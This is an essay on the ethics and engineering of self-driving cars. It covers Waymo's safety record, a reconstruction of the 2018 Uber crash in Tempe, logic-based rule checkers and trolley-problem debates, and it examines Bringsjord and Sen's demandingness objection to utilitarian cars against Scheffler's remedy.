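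The study, *Rise of the machines*, found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. It restricts these results to the cars studied, and its method of coding each report will not scale to larger fleets. It also compares the cars with the average driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that this average includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired, so the advantage over an attentive, sober driver may be smaller.

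Software updates create another difficulty. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that many of the recorded miles come from a system that no longer exists, because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. Engineers must also redo the affected parts of a proof when they change the program, but they at least know which program the proof covers.

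This record is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can prudently build self-driving cars on machine learning. It doesn't test machine learning alone, because Waymo's engineers also set explicit policies, such as treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bringsjord and Sen could also answer that a merely driverless taxi is not the kind of car they meant, but then their warning applies to hardly any car that a company has put on the road.

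Cars with a low injury rate can still break a simple rule repeatedly. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Sataua, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. No one was hurt. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, but the department cited "recurring incursions". Logicians could write "do not enter a closed lane" in one line, but that line could have helped only if the cars had recognised the closures.

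### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a four-lane road. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. Giancola and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the federal investigation. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it did |
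|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian | Nothing |
| About 5.2 | Lidar detected her as "Other", not moving | Nothing |
| Next 2.5 seconds | "Vehicle" and "Other" by turns | Discarded her earlier path at each change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | Discarded her path again |
| 1.5 | "Unknown", now in the car's lane | Planned to steer right |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, with no room to steer round it | Did not yet brake |
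| 0.2 | Collision imminent | Began to brake |

Giancola and colleagues propose a car with several automated reasoners and an adjudicator that picks the strongest argument. They compare two reasoners. The first uses the data that Uber's system used. It concludes that the car need not brake, because it is "more likely than not" that the object is stationary. The second keeps the pedestrian's path whatever label the lidar gives her. By the time of the lidar detection, it concludes that the car must brake, because it is "likely" that she is moving and has not seen the car. The adjudicator picks the second argument because "likely" is one step above "more likely than not" on their 13-point scale.

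Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, took 0.35 seconds to produce the argument against braking and 0.32 seconds to produce the argument for it. If the car had started braking 0.35 seconds after the lidar detection, it would have had about 4.85 seconds to avoid her. However, the prover ran simplified versions of the proofs, because no one had yet implemented everything the full versions required.

The two reasoners differ mainly in their data. Both draw sensible conclusions, but one has the pedestrian's history and the other has discarded it. An ordinary tracking program that kept the record of her path whenever her label changed could have triggered the brakes without a theorem prover. The outcome also did not depend on tenths of a second. At 44 miles per hour a car covers about 20 metres a second, and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops it in about 28 metres.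 Braking 1.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time. Logic would have added a readable record of why the car braked and a principled way to settle the disagreement.

The 2020 paper also proposes a milder remedy than the one Bringsjord had offered carmakers four years before. Bringsjord and Sen wrote that cars of their kind could not be "wisely or even prudently engineered" on the basis of machine learning, whereas Giancola and colleagues call for a hybrid of learning and logic. They think learning is clearly best for working out how hard to press the accelerator. Their example for logic is merging into heavy traffic, when another driver flashes the headlights and one has to infer that the driver has seen the car and means to let it in. They also say that, to their knowledge, no existing reasoner has all the properties they want.

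### Proving limits on conduct

Designers can prove limits on a car's conduct even if they cannot foresee the moves it improvises, so verification need not conflict with the creativity that Bringsjord and Sen demand. Suppose every command to the steering and brakes passes through a small program that blocks forbidden commands. Engineers then need to verify only that program, and the planner that issues the commands can be as inventive or opaque as they like. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a similar technique in a footnote, in which a program must find a proof for its result and only the short piece of code that checks proofs needs traditional verification.

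Creativity makes the limits harder to write. Bringsjord and Sen want a car to mount a pavement or cross a double line when that avoids a crash, so the checker must allow exceptions to the highway code, and someone must think of them beforehand.

The limits also apply to the sensor data, which may not match what is on the road. A checker can guarantee that the car never drives at anything its software represents as a pedestrian about to step into its path. Uber's car could have complied with that rule for most of the last five seconds before the crash in Tempe, because its software represented the pedestrian as some other, stationary object.

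Bringsjord and Sen suggested building ethical control on the seL4 kernel, which has reached production cars as part of the Chinese carmaker Nio's SkyOS operating system. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do with the hardware. Researchers proved that seL4's code meets its specification, assuming the hardware works correctly. Such a kernel could protect an ethical checker from interference by other software. But the proof does not cover the driving software that runs on the kernel, and it has no ethical content. Bringsjord and Sen saw "no reason" why their logic could not be built in, but they had not done this.

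Research on formal traffic rules has advanced mostly in simulation. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the junction rules of the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. Simulated cars query the rules before entering a junction, and monitoring agents record possible violations for later legal assessment. The "must" rules are fairly easy to encode, but much of the Highway Code uses phrases such as "take extra care" and "a safe gap", which someone has to define for a machine. The simulation has three roads and two intersections, and Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct.

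A newer system, described in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026), combines logic with a language model. It uses 152 traffic rules taken from the California Driver Handbook. Cars that each see only part of a junction send facts to a roadside computer, which works out who has right of way and which hazards are hidden from which cars. A language model in each car then uses these conclusions to choose an action, so logic informs the decision but doesn't determine it.

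Saz and colleagues tested this in ten simulated scenarios, with a cap on how much information each car could send. When the cars chose the facts most relevant to the rules, they completed all ten without a collision. When they chose facts without regard to relevance, they had 16 collisions under the same rules, with at least one in every scenario. The experiment excluded perception errors by giving the system written descriptions of each scene, so the facts it did receive were true.

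## Trolley cases, risk management and the demands of utilitarianism

Ethical control can only enforce the ethics that somebody chooses, and writers on self-driving cars disagree about which choices matter most. Patrick Lin and the philosopher Geoff Keeling think dilemmas about unavoidable crashes help settle what a car ought to do. Noah Goodall starts from the small risks that a car imposes on other people during every trip. Bringsjord and Sen think a utilitarian car has a worse problem, because it would hardly ever be justified in taking its passenger anywhere.

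### What dilemmas are for

Lin argued in 2015 that a car cannot always escape a dilemma by braking or by handing control to a person. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind. Lin also cited simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road, but a driver typically has only one or two seconds before an accident.

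In one of Lin's cases, a school bus carrying 28 children comes round a bend on a cliff road, partly in the car's lane. With the bus driver and the car's passenger, 30 people are at risk. If a collision gave each of them a one-in-three chance of dying, it would kill ten people on average, whereas driving off the cliff would kill one. A car that minimises expected deaths would drive off the cliff whenever the average risk of dying in the collision exceeded 1 in 30. Lin allows that this may be the right choice, but the passenger never agreed to it, and the programmer who made it had time to think, so lacks the excuse of a driver taken by surprise.

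Bringsjord and Sen reply that "everyone agrees" such cases are vanishingly unlikely, and that networked cars will mostly prevent them, but they give no data. They are probably right about any single trip, and the death in Tempe involved no choice between victims. But rare events happen regularly across a large fleet. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have arisen about 27 times in the distance Waymo's driverless taxis had covered by June 2026.

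Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases matter even if they are rare. No real gas satisfies the assumptions of the ideal gas law, yet we can learn a good deal about real gases from it. Similarly, an artificial case can show which features of an act make it right or wrong. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the skid will kill the people in the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill one person and deflect the skid. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks that it is permitted to brake, because killing someone is different from letting others die, and because requiring it to kill would be too demanding. So a dilemma can support the same kind of complaint that Bringsjord and Sen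 make against utilitarianism.

Keeling gives up the more literal idea that engineers could turn verdicts about dilemmas into instructions for crashes. To follow them, a car would need to know how many people were involved and how likely each was to survive, and trained systems don't follow such explicit rules anyway.

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends explain how a verdict on a trolley case might instead guide the design of the whole car. Suppose a trolley case persuades two programmers that they should save as many lives as possible. They still have to decide how much of the car's training data to devote to unavoidable crashes. If more crash data would make the car worse at ordinary driving, they will save more lives by leaving it out, even if the car then sometimes hits five people where it could have hit one. The principle drawn from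 the trolley case may therefore recommend a car that gets that case wrong.

### The risks of ordinary driving

In the article published alongside Bringsjord and Sen's, Goodall grants that trolley cases expose people's intuitions and can reveal the faults of a proposed rule. For example, a car that always minimised harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and so penalise the careful rider. But real driving rarely involves a choice between two certain outcomes. A car may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will step out, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear.

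Goodall therefore proposes risk management, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people carries a risk of one death. In a Google patent that Goodall discusses, a car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would show whether the truck is waiting for the light or has broken down, but an undetected car might be there. The software compares the value of the better view with the harm of a collision multiplied by its probability.

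A second patent shows why this is an ethical matter even when no crash is imminent. In it, a car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, since hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though nobody consulted either group. If small, cheap cars mostly belong to poorer people, the policy may also look discriminatory. Goodall borrows a list of questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether they had any say in it.

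Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, also calls the trolley problem a red herring, because a car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single decision with known results. For Roff, the important choices are which goals and rewards engineers set, and how they trade off the ones that conflict.

Like Bringsjord and Sen, Goodall wants investigators to be able to trace why a car acted as it did, and sees this as an advantage of risk management over machine learning. Goodall also says risk management is based on utilitarianism. But in both patents, the car compares only ways of continuing a trip its passenger has chosen. Bringsjord and Sen ask what would happen if it compared that trip with everything else it could do.

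### The demandingness objection

They take the objection from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), though Bringsjord first heard it from Michael Zimmerman, a teacher in graduate school. In it, someone reading a magazine comes to a full-page appeal saying that a small donation will feed a starving child for a year. An act utilitarian can't turn the page without donating, because donating clearly produces more happiness.

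The reader donates, and is now late for the shops. A beggar without legs, who has a young family to support, is sitting on the pavement outside. Shopping would take 45 minutes, there is tinned food at home and the wine on the shopping list is a luxury, so the cash should go to the beggar. Then the reader remembers that the rescue mission round the corner is asking for volunteers. There is always something better to do than buy dinner. Most of us think buying dinner is permissible, and if we are right, act utilitarianism is false.

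Bringsjord and Sen then put a car in the reader's place. A car that can reason about many other agents will notice countless chances to do more good than it does by taking one person from A to B. They imagine millions of connected cars pooling what they perceive and searching for the best joint plan, eventually joined by traffic lights, phones, drones, service robots and smart toys. The machines would be obliged to replace their owners' plans with ones that no human could follow in real time. Bringsjord and Sen call this the "tentacular" demandingness objection. They say carmakers are "guaranteed" to face this problem continuously, unlike the dilemmas.

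### What a detour is worth

Bringsjord and Sen give no numbers, but an illustration can use two official American values from 2015 that Goodall quotes: $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. The illustration treats dollars as a stand-in for happiness and leaves out fuel, wear and the risk of the extra driving.

At $13.30 an hour, a 20-minute delay to one passenger costs about $4.43. If the detour has a probability *p* of preventing a death, its expected benefit is *p* × $9.4 million. The benefit equals the cost when *p* is about 1 in 2.1 million, so a utilitarian car should make the detour whenever the chance is better than that. A 1 in 10,000 chance would be worth $940, enough to justify a delay of about 71 hours.

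Current values hardly change the result. The US Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at $14.2 million, with 2025 as the base year. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists $21.80 an hour for personal car travel in its 2026 comparison of state and federal values. With these figures, the delay costs $7.27 and the threshold is about 1 in 1.95 million.

Suppose the car passes a broken-down vehicle on a dark road and could shield it by parking behind it with its lights flashing. This may well have a better than 1 in 2 million chance of saving a life. The car can drive on when help arrives, but it must repeat the calculation at the next broken-down vehicle, and the passenger's journey is worth no more than before. Carrying four passengers instead of one only raises the 2015 threshold to about 1 in 530,000.

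The official values are a rough guide to what a utilitarian should count. The US Department of Transportation bases the value of travel time on a percentage of hourly income, which is not a measure of happiness. Goodall also warns that the value per death prevented is for choosing between safety measures, and that nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. People will spend far more to save someone in evident danger. Correcting for that would increase the demands on the car, at least where it could help such a person.

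### Which ethics do buyers, makers and governments favour?

Bringsjord and Sen call it an "empirical fact" that act utilitarianism is the first choice of the companies building such cars and of the governments regulating them, or would be once they had read the article. They cite no survey, company statement or regulation.

In the surveys behind *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. Law360's *Why We Must Teach Self-Driving Cars How to Crash* (2017) says that people's ethics change with where they are standing. Bonnefon and his colleagues did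 not ask about detours. Losing 20 minutes is much less bad than dying, but it would happen far more often, and it is hard to imagine people paying for a car that delayed them that much every day.

The company to which Bringsjord and Sen addressed their argument soon had to take a position on crashes. In October 2016 a magazine quoted a Mercedes-Benz safety manager as saying that the car should save the person inside it, because that was the life it could most surely save. Daimler disowned the remark as reported and said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives. Neither position is utilitarian. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, a blog post that mentions Mercedes, suggests that companies avoid the subject because openness would be a public-relations nightmare. If so, their public statements are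 weak evidence of what they build.

Germany's ethics commission published a code for automated driving in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote its first two principles in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. These make safety for all road users the main purpose of automation and allow licensing only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A utilitarian could accept both. But the code puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable crash, though programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics.

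The UK Government wants the organisations behind self-driving cars to be accountable for their "safe and ethical" performance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on careful and competent human drivers, who do not look for strangers to help while they drive.

Bringsjord and Sen have a better case when they say that much public policy rests implicitly on utilitarian calculation. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, the department must prepare an economic analysis for every rule it proposes or adopts, and it uses values for lives and travel time in some of these analyses. But officials make that calculation once, when they choose a rule, and don't expect drivers to repeat it at every junction. This approach is closer to rule utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if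 people generally accepted them.

### Impossible to build, or only to sell?

Bringsjord and Sen say that if the governing theory is utilitarianism, it will be "impossible to engineer an ethically correct self-driving car". Their reason is that Daimler would not be keen on a car that never did what its customers expected. That is a reason nobody would buy the car. If act utilitarianism is true, a car that leaves its passenger at the kerb to save lives is doing what it should. If the theory is false, as the demandingness objection is meant to show, a utilitarian car will often act wrongly, but a car built on a better theory might not. Either way, the objection doesn't show that an ethically correct car is impossible.

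The obvious reply is to limit the car's task to driving people safely where they want to go. Bringsjord and Sen call this "strangely ad hoc", because anyone who builds machines to do the most good has no reason to stop them from doing more. But a utilitarian carmaker does have a reason, because nobody would buy a car that kept abandoning its passengers. Building one would do little good, whereas a dependable car that crashes less often than people do could prevent many deaths. This reply relies on a distinction Keeling describes. Utilitarians can hold that happiness makes acts right without holding that anyone should decide what to do by calculating it. Basl and Behrends's programmers follow similar reasoning when they save more lives by not training for dilemmas.

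This reply justifies a limit only as far as the limit does good. If passengers would tolerate one short rescue stop a week, a utilitarian carmaker should program the stop. The objection also applies to the carmaker's engineers, who could perhaps do more good by working on malaria instead of cars.

Rule utilitarians could adopt a simple rule, such as taking passengers where they ask but stopping for an emergency directly ahead. Critics have long replied that a rule with an exception for every case where breaking it does more good amounts to act utilitarianism. A common answer is that people can't learn or reliably follow such complicated rules. That answer is weaker for a machine, but it still has some force because passengers and other drivers need to be able to predict what a car will do.

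Scheffler proposed a remedy in the book that Bringsjord and Sen cite for the objection. On his view, agents may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple, so they need not do what is best overall when the sacrifice would be too great. If the multiple were 1,000, the passenger's 20 minutes would count as $4,433 and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,100. The car could then ignore most remote chances of doing good, but it would still have to stop for someone who had collapsed in the road.

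A car has no interests of its own to protect, so the permission has to belong to the passenger. Somebody must then decide whether passengers choose the multiple themselves or a regulator sets it for everyone. The demand that remains is closer to the question Goodall (2014) raises in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* of whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if we should divert the trolley in the standard case.

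Finally, the calculation may be too hard for any machine. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, supposes that an agent can consult an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan. Choosing the best of *n* single actions then takes only about *n* steps. But if the agent can combine actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and more if their order matters. Twenty actions give about a million plans, or more than six quintillion if different orders count separately. Without the oracle, the agent must also predict the results of its actions, which is intractable in general, even if approximate answers are enough. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

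The intractability of finding the best joint plan is a much better argument for impossibility than the one Bringsjord and Sen offer, and it counts heavily against their picture of the network. If each of 250 million cars had only two options, the number of joint plans would have about 75 million digits. But a car can rule out taking its passenger to the cinema without finding the best plan. It only has to compare the trip with one better alternative, such as the stop behind the broken-down vehicle. So intractability makes perfect obedience to act utilitarianism impossible, but most of the demandingness objection remains.

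### Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy

Bringsjord rejects every theory that judges acts only by their consequences, and prefers an approach inspired by Leibniz and Chisholm that arranges kinds of act in a hierarchy. Traditional systems for reasoning about duty classify acts as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Bringsjord's hierarchy also includes acts that are good but not obligatory, and divides them into the courteous, such as wishing a shop assistant a nice day, and the heroic, such as running into a burning building to save someone. It has a matching category of bad acts, divided into those done in bad faith and outright "deviltry".

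The hierarchy allows an answer to the magazine appeal, that donating can be good without being a duty. The reader may therefore turn the page, and a car may drive past a chance to help. Bringsjord and Sen would have carmakers build in only the obligations, so it matters where the obligations end. An engineer can't determine from the list of categories whether stopping behind the broken-down vehicle is a duty or a kindness, or whether the answer changes when the chance of saving a life rises from one in a million to one in ten.

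In the laboratory scenes with the puppet Bert, only the robot that destroys itself goes beyond its duty, which suggests that where duty ends depends partly on how much the helper must sacrifice, as it does for Scheffler. But Bringsjord and Sen do not state a rule. They also defer their defence of the hierarchy, and don't explain what it takes from Leibniz. Logicians could certainly make a rule precise once someone proposed it. But Bringsjord and Sen make the stronger claim that nobody can solve the problem without logicians, even though Scheffler's permission and the distinction Keeling describes came from ordinary moral philosophy.
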